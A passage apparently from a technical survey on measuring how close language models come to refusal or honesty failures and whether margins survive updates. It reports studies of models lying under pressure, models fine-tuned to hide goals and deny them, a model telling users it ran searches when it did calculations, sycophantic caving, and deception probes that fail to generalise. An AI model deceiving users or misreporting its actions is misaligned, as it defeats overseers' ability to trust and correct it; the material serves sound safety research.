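An estimate of zero is the most dangerous of these errors for a developer deciding whether a margin is adequate. Parulekar and Liu find that the ranking of the methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised. When the penalty was heavy, recombination beat their own method. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds, partly because the internal values their method explores may not correspond to any real text.

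Their method can also measure margins directly. It scores each input by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and counts a failure when this score reaches zero. With a threshold of −0.4 instead, the same procedure would estimate how often the margin is 0.4 or less. Such small margins are more common than outright failures, so their frequency is easier to estimate. However, all these results are for single output tokens from networks of up to four layers, which are much simpler than whole replies from a large chatbot.

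Angell and colleagues study full replies from models of 1 to 14 billion weights. For each request, they estimate the probability of a harmful reply by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values so that it is more likely to comply. They then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method requires access to the weights, and they tested it only on single requests to models that do not reason before answering.

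### Forecasting the worst input

A different approach predicts the worst result among many more inputs than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour. They rescale the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to them, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. If the property limits the probability of failure to *L*, the smallest margin is *L* minus the highest probability among the queries, so forecasting that probability also forecasts the smallest margin.

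An invented example shows how quickly the margin can disappear. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose it halves with every tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Highest probability of failure | Smallest margin if the limit is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 4.97 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 13.5% | −8.5 points |
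| 100,000 | 37% | −32 points |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would see a comfortable margin, but the trend predicts a violation within 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful reply among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, with an average error of about a factor of 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

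A forecast that is too low in a third of cases needs a generous allowance for error before anyone compares it with a change bound. The longest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, but a public chatbot may receive billions. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues make a similar assumption when they predict the worst case on unseen queries. They randomly assigned 30% of their rewordings to measurement and 70% to checking the forecast, so most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests they had already measured.

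### Choosing the distribution

All these estimates depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice matters. Its tool, RareTrap, estimates how often a prompt causes an extremely long or repetitive response. RareTrap generates random prompts with the help of a second language model and needs no access to the tested model's internals.

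Switching only the model that supplied the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.93% from another, but the two estimates for Qwen3-14B were 0.33% and 0.39%. Eshra and colleagues say that these figures are suitable for comparing models under a common distribution, but not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

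A filter can restrict the domain, but the model's own margin still matters on the prompts that pass the filter. In RareTrap, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The blocked share fell to about 30% as RareTrap concentrated on prompts that produced longer responses.

Real conversations are the most relevant source of inputs. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now replays past conversations with it to estimate how often it will misbehave. This checks the new model directly, so the test needs no margin in the old one. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the method cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and its estimates for rare cases can be off by a factor of about ten. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot repeat the test because the conversations are private.

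*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) offers some support for relying on the original model's record when an update changes little. OpenAI's simulation was more accurate than tests made of deliberately difficult prompts for 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. But across 20 categories, its average error was no lower than that of assuming the previous model's rate would continue. Among the 9 categories whose real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation beat this assumption in only 3. However, a developer learns which categories changed this little only after release.

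### Inputs that matter only after the update

An update can change which inputs are relevant. A model that gains a longer memory, a new language or the ability to use a web browser will receive inputs outside the original domain. Jones and colleagues note that users may put models to new uses as capabilities improve, and that attackers adapt their queries to the model. The original margins do not cover the new inputs, even if the update barely changes the model's behaviour on the old ones.

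The developer can sometimes bound the effect of a shift in use. If no input becomes more than *K* times as common, the share of inputs with too little margin grows by at most a factor of *K*. For example, if users start sending some of those inputs up to 50 times as often, a share of 0.1% can rise to at most 5%. No value of *K* covers an input that had a probability of zero in the original distribution, so the developer has to test the updated model on it.

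Some original margins also depend on the model's lack of skill. If the model codes poorly, its attempt at malicious software may be harmless because it doesn't work, so a judge rating harm would record a large margin even if the model never refuses. After an update that improves the model's coding, the same request could produce working malicious software. The change bound would have to cover this request too, but a bound that developers estimate from ordinary coding questions may not cover it.

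In a conversation, the update changes the inputs as well as the outputs, because the model reads its own earlier replies. If the updated model phrases its first answer differently, it reads the second question in a context that the original model never produced. Replayed conversations have this problem too, since the earlier replies come from an older model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* isolates the resulting error by having one model continue both its predecessor's conversations and its own.

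The update may introduce a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had defined. AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI discovered what it called "calculator hacking" while testing GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tools to do calculations but told users it was running searches. No earlier measurement of margin could have ruled this out, because a developer has to state a safety property before measuring how far a model is from violating it.

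### Inputs on which the original model already fails

On some inputs the original model violates the property, so its margin is zero or negative. If the property forbids any harmful reply, this is true for most of the requests that Angell and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B. As in the comparison of pruned and full networks, a bound on the change can show only that the updated model still fails on these inputs, or, if the original margin is close to zero, may not settle whether it fails.

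The developer can exclude the failing inputs from the domain and block them at run time, or repair the model and check it again. Otherwise, the developer can claim at most that the updated model is no worse on these inputs.

Even showing that the updated model is no worse than the original requires more than showing that the change is small. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some request 2% of the time, the limit is 0.1%, and the total variation distance between the two models' replies is 1%. The updated model's rate is then between 1% and 3%, which violates the limit in every case and could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the original rate. To show that the rate has not risen, the developer needs a signed bound on the change or a direct comparison of the two models.

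Directly comparing the two models' failure rates is difficult when failures are rare. If the original model fails on a request once in 10,000 replies, 10,000 samples from each model will produce about one failure from the original and about two from an updated model that fails twice as often. Chance often produces a difference of that size. The developer would need far more samples, or importance sampling for both models, to show that the update had not doubled the failure rate on that request.

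## Measuring the margin of refusal

A pass-or-fail test records whether a model refused a request. To use the margin condition, a developer also needs to know how close the model came to complying. Researchers have estimated this from the model's scores at the start of a reply, from its internal values, from the probability that it refuses, and from how much random noise its weights can tolerate.

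None of these methods measures harm directly. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests for both explicit refusal and safety, and the two scores disagreed on 9,653 replies (about 11%). In 92% of these disagreements, a safety classifier rated the reply safe even though it contained no standard refusal phrase. A model can therefore have a small refusal margin on a request that it handles safely without explicitly refusing.

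### The gap at the first token

Many refusals start with a recognisable token, such as "Sorry", and many compliant answers start with one like "Sure". The refusal logit gap is the highest logit on a list of refusal tokens minus the highest logit on a list of compliance tokens, measured just before the model writes its first token.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) measured this gap on the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. It tested small models from three families, before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

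| Model | Median gap before that training | Median gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

The training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of prompts, depending on the model. The trained models' most probable first token was on the refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of prompts.

A gap of *g* logits makes the leading refusal token *e^g* times as likely as the leading compliance token, which is about 4.5 times for the Qwen median and about 330,000 times for the Llama median. An update that moves each logit by 0.75 could close the median Qwen gap. Because these are medians, half of the prompts have a smaller gap.

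In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler score, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". They chose it because, unlike a count of refusals, it changes smoothly with the weights. For each example in a fine-tuning data set, they calculate how steeply the score falls in the direction the example would push the weights. Multiplying this slope by the size of the training step estimates how many logits of margin the example would remove. They remove the most damaging examples before training, which kept the success rate of harmful requests below 6% in their tests.

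Their method estimates the margin and the change in the same units, which few other methods do. But the estimate is reliable only for small steps, and they calculate it on the original model with a single test prompt, so it is not a bound.

The token "I" is also ambiguous, because it can begin "I can't" or "I can help". *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 658 harmless prompts that a model answered without a detected refusal. The typical probability was about 25% for "I" as the first token but only 0.3% for "I can't" as the opening.

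### How well the gap predicts the reply

Researchers usually use the ROC-AUC to measure how well the gap predicts refusal. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested 100 harmful prompts on four models and found a ROC-AUC between 0.66 and 0.98 for individual models and 0.84 for the combined data. The models refused none of the requests with a negative gap and 94% of those with a gap above 20. An AI judge rated only 48% of 167 replies with negative gaps as harmful.

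In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used a similar margin to predict harmful replies. Averaging it over the first five tokens, instead of measuring it just before the first, raised the ROC-AUC from 0.680 to 0.771. Their fixed list of English words worked poorly on Qwen, and they warn that raw margins are not comparable between models. The method also needs the logits of all the listed tokens, but many online services return at most the 20 most probable ones.

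The first token is least informative for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, to track the model's tendency to refuse during the reasoning. In models with poor safety results, the probe's score stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, which a measurement at the start would have missed.

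*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tracks refusal without a probe. It cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, lets the model finish ten times from that point, and scores the ten answers. A developer could do the same to find where in the reasoning refusal is least likely, though ten samples give only a rough estimate.

### The gap layer by layer

A developer can also calculate the refusal gap inside the model with the logit lens, which converts the values after any layer to logits as if that layer were the last.

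In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal and compliance logits across layers to study how ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal. They trained a model on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Before the fine-tuning, the refusal logit rose through the late layers and ended above the compliance logit. Afterwards it still rose, but the compliance logit rose earlier and reached a higher level, so the average gap (refusal minus compliance) never became positive. A developer who monitored only the refusal logit would have underestimated how much refusal had weakened.

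They next copied internal values from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's values restored 96.9% of the original gap. A model calculates its logits directly from those values, so copying them should restore almost the whole gap wherever the damage arose. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying their values restored less of the gap, which suggests that much of the damage arose in the later layers.

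Other results support the view that the model could still recognise harmful requests. Retraining on just ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. Without retraining, starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama-3.1-8B version.

In the same experiments, a perfect safety test score revealed little about the margin. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on only 256 safety examples. Before fine-tuning, neither this version nor the one with more safety training gave a harmful answer on the safety test. After fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the version with less safety training gave harmful answers to 85.7% of requests, compared with 59.6% for the other. The published gaps are averages over prompts, so they do not show which requests initially had small margins.

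The gap can also be a small difference between large opposing contributions. Li, Wu and Liu found that most layers in Qwen-3-4B pushed towards compliance and four late layers pushed towards refusal, one of them by 53 logits. If an update weakened that layer's contribution by 5%, the gap would shrink by about 2.7 logits.

Internal values can also suggest where to look for small margins. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, subtracted a model's average internal values on harmless English prompts from those on harmful ones to get an English "refusal direction". They calculated the same difference for prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and measured how much of the English direction it contained. The share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and about 27% for Swahili in a Llama model. They did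 not count refusals in these languages, and a percentage of a direction cannot be compared with a change in logits. Still, a developer who has measured margins only in English has good reason to measure them in these languages too.

### The probability of refusing

The most direct way to measure the margin is to send the model the same request many times and count how often it refuses. Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights in *The Instability of Safety*. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

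Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while no request about self-harm was that unstable. Some of the variation came from the judges, since one gave mixed labels to 32% of prompts for Llama and another to 27%.

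Twenty replies are enough to find prompts near the boundary but too few to establish a large margin. If all 20 are refusals, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Verifying a strict limit therefore requires far more replies or importance sampling.

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can calculate part of the probability of refusal without sampling. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, each calculated as the product of its tokens' probabilities. If no phrase on the list is the beginning of another, the total is a lower limit on the probability that the reply opens with a refusal.

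*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) applied this approach to five models, using 22 refusal openings. The total was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the original models and between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it fell from 0.86 to 0.05.

Such a total works well for detecting large changes, but it cannot set a strict limit on failures. With a total of 0.86, the remaining 14% could be refusals worded differently, harmless answers or harmful ones. A shorter list of openings misses more refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses only the opening "I can't", with either a straight or a curly apostrophe because the two are different tokens. This opening accounted for about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled replies, and its log-probability predicted refusal with a ROC-AUC of 0.764.

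The log-probability of a complete refusal covers more of the reply. Wang and colleagues use the seven-token sentence "I can't fulfill that request." and add up the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, which gives a total in nats. Longer sentences tend to have lower totals, so some researchers divide by the number of tokens to make sentences of different lengths easier to compare. The result is no longer the log-probability of the whole sentence, so a developer cannot compare it with a bound on how much that log-probability changes.

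If an update moves each logit by at most *t*, the log-probability of any token changes by at most 2*t*, and that of a seven-token sentence by at most 14*t*. When *t* is 0.1, a seven-token refusal that had a probability of 90% before the update is guaranteed only a probability of at least about 22% after it.

Tracking the odds gives a much better bound. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the combined probability of all the others, and they can fall by at most a factor of *e^(2t)*. If each of the seven tokens has a probability of 98.5%, the whole sentence has a probability of 90%. When *t* is 0.1, the probability of each token remains at least 98.2%, and that of the sentence at least 88%.

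### Tolerance to random changes in the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured tolerance to changes in the weights themselves. They moved the weights in steps along a random direction and sent the model 80 AdvBench prompts at each step. They scaled the change to each layer, so a step of 0.5 changes a layer by half the length of its weights. They counted a reply without a refusal phrase as a failure.

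They found a basin like those described earlier in all four open-weight models they tested, and they call it a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin more formally, as the set of step sizes along two random directions at which the failure rate stays below a threshold.

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin with the VISAGE score, which is 100 minus the failure rate in percent, averaged over steps from −0.5 to 0.5 and over three random directions. Llama 3 scored highest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. On all 520 AdvBench prompts, the unchanged models had failure rates of 0.2% to 2.5%, so the score separated models that had nearly the same results on an ordinary test. Peng and colleagues also report that models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning.

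Later papers use the score mostly to compare models after an update. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, compares methods for restoring a fine-tuned model's safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 random directions and fine-tunes two models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in three different ways.

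| Model | Training examples | VISAGE score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none (original) | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| | moderate effect on weights | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| | random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| | largest effect on weights | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none (original) | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| | moderate effect on weights | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| | random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| | largest effect on weights | 48.9 | 15.1% |

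Within each model, a lower score went with a higher failure rate. But a developer who plans to skip checking the updated model has only the original's score, and here the original scores wrongly predicted which model would fail more often. Qwen started with the higher score but ended with the higher failure rate in all three comparisons. Bach and colleagues set the range of step sizes separately for each model, which may explain why the scores do not compare well between models. They also note that calculating the score takes a lot of computation.

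The average can also hide the width of the basin. Suppose one model never fails at steps up to 0.25 and fails 80% of the time beyond that, while another fails 40% of the time at every step, including zero. Both score 60. The score also mostly reflects very large changes. In the earlier comparison of weight distances, the fine-tuned models had moved by at most 8% of the length of their original weights, but 84% of the range that Peng and colleagues average over lies beyond that.

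Testing more random directions would not turn the score into a bound. Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score intact at the noise level they tested. Testing 44 directions without a failure is enough to support such a claim, but the remaining directions, less than 10% of the total, can include the highly damaging one that their search found.

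### Matching the units

The margin condition subtracts the largest possible change from the margin, so both must measure the same quantity. To compare a refusal gap of 12.7 logits with a weight distance of 3.14, we need something like a Lipschitz constant to convert the distance into a bound on the change in logits.

| Measure of margin | Units | Bound to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap at the first token | logits | largest fall in the gap, or twice the largest change in any logit |
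| Failure limit minus the failure probability | probability | total variation distance between the two models' complete replies |
| Log-probability of a fixed refusal, minus the lowest acceptable value | nats | largest fall in that sentence's log-probability |
| VISAGE score | percentage points, averaged over random changes | none that covers fine-tuning |

The margin and the bound on the change must describe the same quantity as well as share the same units. A bound on the change averaged over prompts cannot be compared with the margin on one prompt, and a bound for the first token does not cover the fifth. The developer also has to measure both with the same system prompt, token lists and temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5, for instance, doubles both the gap and any change in it.

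### A worked protocol

This procedure pairs a margin in logits with a bound a developer can prove. It covers updates to a model's output table, which holds one row of weights per token and turns the last layer's values into logits. All other weights stay fixed, and the model must not use the same table to read its input. The numbers are invented.

1. **State the property and the domain.** On four listed prompts, with a fixed system prompt and temperature zero, the model must refuse.
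2. **Record the original replies.** A person confirms that each one is a refusal from beginning to end.
3. **Measure the margin at every token.** It is the logit of the token that the model wrote minus the highest logit of any other token. A list of compliance tokens is not enough here, because a token on neither list could overtake the refusal.
4. **Limit the update.** No row of the output table may move by more than an L2 distance of 0.05.
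5. **Calculate the largest fall in the margin.** A logit can change by at most 0.05 times the L2 length of the last layer's values at that token. The margin can fall by twice as much.
6. **Compare the two at every token.** The guarantee for a prompt holds only if the margin is larger at every token of the reply, including the marker that ends it.

The table shows, for each prompt, the token with the least room to spare.

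| Prompt | Logit of the token written | Highest other logit | Margin | Length of the last layer's values | Largest fall in the margin | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.0 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 30 | 3.0 | yes |
| B | 21.2 | 17.0 | 4.2 | 32 | 3.2 | yes |
| C | 19.6 | 17.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 2.8 | no |
| D | 18.9 | 18.6 | 0.3 | 31 | 3.1 | no |

Every permitted update leaves the replies to prompts A and B unchanged, word for word. The first token's margin is too large for any permitted update to change that token. The model then computes the second token from the same text as before, so the same argument applies to it and to each later token.

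Prompts C and D have no such guarantee. To cover prompt C, the developer would have to tighten the limit on each row from 0.05 to just under 0.043. Prompt D would need a limit below 0.0049, about a tenth of the original. The developer could instead keep the limit at 0.05 and run each updated model on C and D.

If the model samples its tokens, the developer can measure the margin in odds. On prompt A, the update can lower the odds of the weakest token by a factor of *e³*, or about 20. For the chance of a different token at that position to stay below 0.1% after the update, it must be below about 0.005% in the original model. The chances of a different token at the other positions add to the total.

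Running the updated model and reading its replies would be quicker for a single update and four prompts. The calculation saves work when there are many updates, because one set of measurements covers every update within the limit. It does not cover updates that change earlier layers, because these also change the last layer's values. The developer would then need a bound on that change too.

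## Measuring the margin of honesty

A model is honest if it says what it believes, and accurate if its beliefs match the facts. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be honestly mistaken, or it may believe the capital is Canberra and be lying to please the user. The checker therefore has to find out what the model believes before measuring any margin.

### Establishing a belief

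*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced MASK, a set of 1,500 examples that does this with several prompts per example. Each example concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier false statement.

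The evaluator then asks about the same proposition three times without pressure, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the answers are consistent, MASK treats them as the model's belief. Another AI model converts every reply into a value for the proposition, and a program checks whether the pressured statement matches the belief. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

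In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) leave out the intent to deceive and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation clearly states the fact, for instance in the result of a web search.
- The model reliably gives a different answer once the pressure is removed.
- The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without learning the fact.

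### A margin across several prompts

Because honesty is a relation between answers, an update can break it by changing either one. Let *b* be the log-odds of "true" over "false" when someone asks about a proposition neutrally, and *s* the log-odds under pressure. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, so 90% against 10% gives 2.2. The model is honest about the proposition if *b* and *s* have the same sign, and its margin is then

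*the smaller of |b| and |s|*

An update that moves each by less than this cannot make the model dishonest. If there are several neutral questions, *b* comes from the one with the weakest answer. The values below are invented.

| Case | Neutral log-odds *b* | Log-odds under pressure *s* | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm belief, firm answer | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Firm belief, answer close to giving way | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
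| Weak belief, firm answer | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Lie | 4.0 | −1.0 | none |

In the third case, an update could reverse the belief and leave the pressured answer unchanged. The answer would then be a lie, and a developer who had bounded only the change in the pressured answer would miss it. This can easily happen because fine-tuning often aims to teach new facts. If an update reverses both the belief and the pressured answer, the model stays honest even though both changed a lot.

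MASK would often exclude the third case, because it records inconsistent answers as "no belief" and does not count the example as a lie. Log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a probability of 57%, and three independent answers at that probability all agree only about 27% of the time.

### How often models lied on MASK

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Grok 2 on 63.0%. The models had no margin on the examples where they lied, so verifying only the change to a model could not have covered the whole benchmark.

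The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it does not measure how close a model came to lying on those examples. It also includes evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief. An update that made a model vaguer, or made it forget facts, could therefore raise the score without increasing the number of true statements.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer therefore cannot assume an update that makes a model more knowledgeable will preserve its honesty margins.

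### The log-odds of the truthful answer

Log-odds under pressure are the easiest honesty margin to compare with a change bound, because both can be expressed in logits. If the model has to answer with one of two tokens, the log-odds are the difference between the tokens' logits, as with the refusal gap. Free-form replies are harder to measure, since the developer has to sample many of them and judge which value each one asserts. For numerical MASK propositions, the developer also has to group together all values other than the one the model believes.

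Forcing a yes-or-no answer makes the measurement easier but can distort it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven frontier models whether an action was wrong and also whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these questions. Under pressure, the models' answers shifted towards "no", whether "no" meant that the action was acceptable or that it was wrong. To cancel this bias, they average over both phrasings and both orders of the options.

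The average is useful for comparing models, but it can overstate the margin on a particular prompt. For example, suppose a model favours the truthful answer by 1.5 logits and the word "no" by 1. Its margin is 2.5 when the truthful answer is "no" and 0.5 when it is "yes". The average is 1.5, yet an update that moves the log-odds by 0.6 could make the model lie when the question is phrased so that the truthful answer is "yes".

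A related measure is the log-odds of admitting a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". They tested this on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The score separated false denials from honest ones with a median ROC-AUC of 0.913. The score is good evidence of whether the model has already lied, but it does not measure how close an honest answer came to being a lie.

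### How much pressure changes the answer

Another possible measure of the margin is how much pressure a model withstands before it changes its answer. Suppose each user objection lowers the log-odds of the truthful answer by 0.8, and an update lowers all these log-odds by 0.7.

| Objections so far | Original log-odds | Log-odds after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
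| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The original model withstands three objections and the updated one only two.

Real pressure does not increase in equal steps. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations about 760,000 times, each time with a matching control that left out the user's pushback. Some pushback asserted the opposite verdict, and some only challenged the model's answer. The table shows how many percentage points a fairly confident opposing opinion and a mildly worded challenge each added to the share of changed verdicts on 240 moral questions.

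| Model | Opposing opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between resistance to the two kinds of pushback was −0.01, so a model's resistance to one kind barely predicted its resistance to the other. The effect of pushback did not rise steadily with the confidence the user expressed, so even for one kind of pushback there may be no single level of confidence at which the model gives way.

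The models changed their verdicts most on questions where they had been undecided. Huang and Zhang first asked each question 21 times without pressure. The opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where at least four answers differed from the majority than on those where all 21 agreed. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the divided questions, of which there were only ten, and 17.5 on the unanimous ones. Unanimous answers therefore suggest a larger margin but don't guarantee one.

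A model that changes its answer may be lying, or the user may have changed its belief. For this reason, MASK avoids prompts that claim new evidence. Moral questions have no agreed answer to check against, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. One model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. To tell a lie from a change of mind, the developer would have to repeat the question in a neutral setting after the pushback.

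Other studies suggest that much of this movement does not correct errors. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges that offered no new answer made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% after the user made a false claim.

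Short tests may also end before the pressure is strong enough to change the model's position. *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. A model that keeps its position after one objection could still abandon it later in such a conversation.

Ren and colleagues tried to measure incentives more directly. They asked models to choose between outcomes, including returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models with higher estimates lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52 when the researchers included examples without a consistent belief. The estimate helps explain why some models lie more than others, but it averages over 20 outcomes unrelated to any particular MASK prompt, so a developer cannot subtract a change bound from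 it.

### Distance from a probe's boundary

A deception probe classifies a model's internal values as honest or deceptive. The simplest kind multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and reports deception if the total is above zero. If *h* is the list of internal values, *w* the list of probe weights and *c* the constant, the distance from the boundary is

*|w·h + c| / ‖w‖*

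where ‖*w*‖ is the L2 length of the probe's weights. If the total is −3 and that length is 2, the distance is 1.5. An update that moves the internal values by less than 1.5 cannot change the probe's verdict.

An update can change whether the model lies without changing a probe's score. Suppose the probe reads layer 20 at the end of the prompt and the update changes only later layers. The score stays exactly the same on every prompt, but the later layers may now turn the same internal values into a false answer.

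The distance is also only as meaningful as the probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights, using instructed lies, deceptive roleplay and examples from MASK. For the largest model, the ROC-AUC scores were:

| Probe trained on | Instructed lies | Roleplay | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
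| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on instructed lies did worse than guessing on MASK, giving an honest reply a higher deception score than a dishonest one about 85% of the time. Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the examples where the model was instructed to lie, it gave the correct answer anyway, and the probes scored these answers almost the same as real lies. The probes may have detected the instruction instead of the lie.

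Probes do considerably better with more varied training data. Changing the writing style, for example to that of a pirate, reduced the 27B probe's score to chance, but adding four styles to its training data raised its average score on four other styles to 0.983. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources. Their best probe scored 0.987 at detecting hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a test for AI agents, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

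Even a good probe may measure only some of the directions that encode deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found about 20 such separate directions in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-weight one. A reply can be far from the boundary along one direction and close to it along another.

### Probes after an update

The developer can use the distance as a margin only if the original model's probe also works on the updated model. Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained scores between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of their eight fine-tuned models, but they trained a separate probe for each model. Their results show that probes can detect lies in fine-tuned models, but don't show that the original model's probe would have detected them.

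The most direct tests of old probes on updated models cover safety properties other than honesty. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, private data, high-stakes situations and refusal on two models, then applied them unchanged after quantization or fine-tuning. The ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases after quantization and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. The rate varied by task, from 8% for refusal to 57% for private data, so the rate for deception probes is hard to predict.

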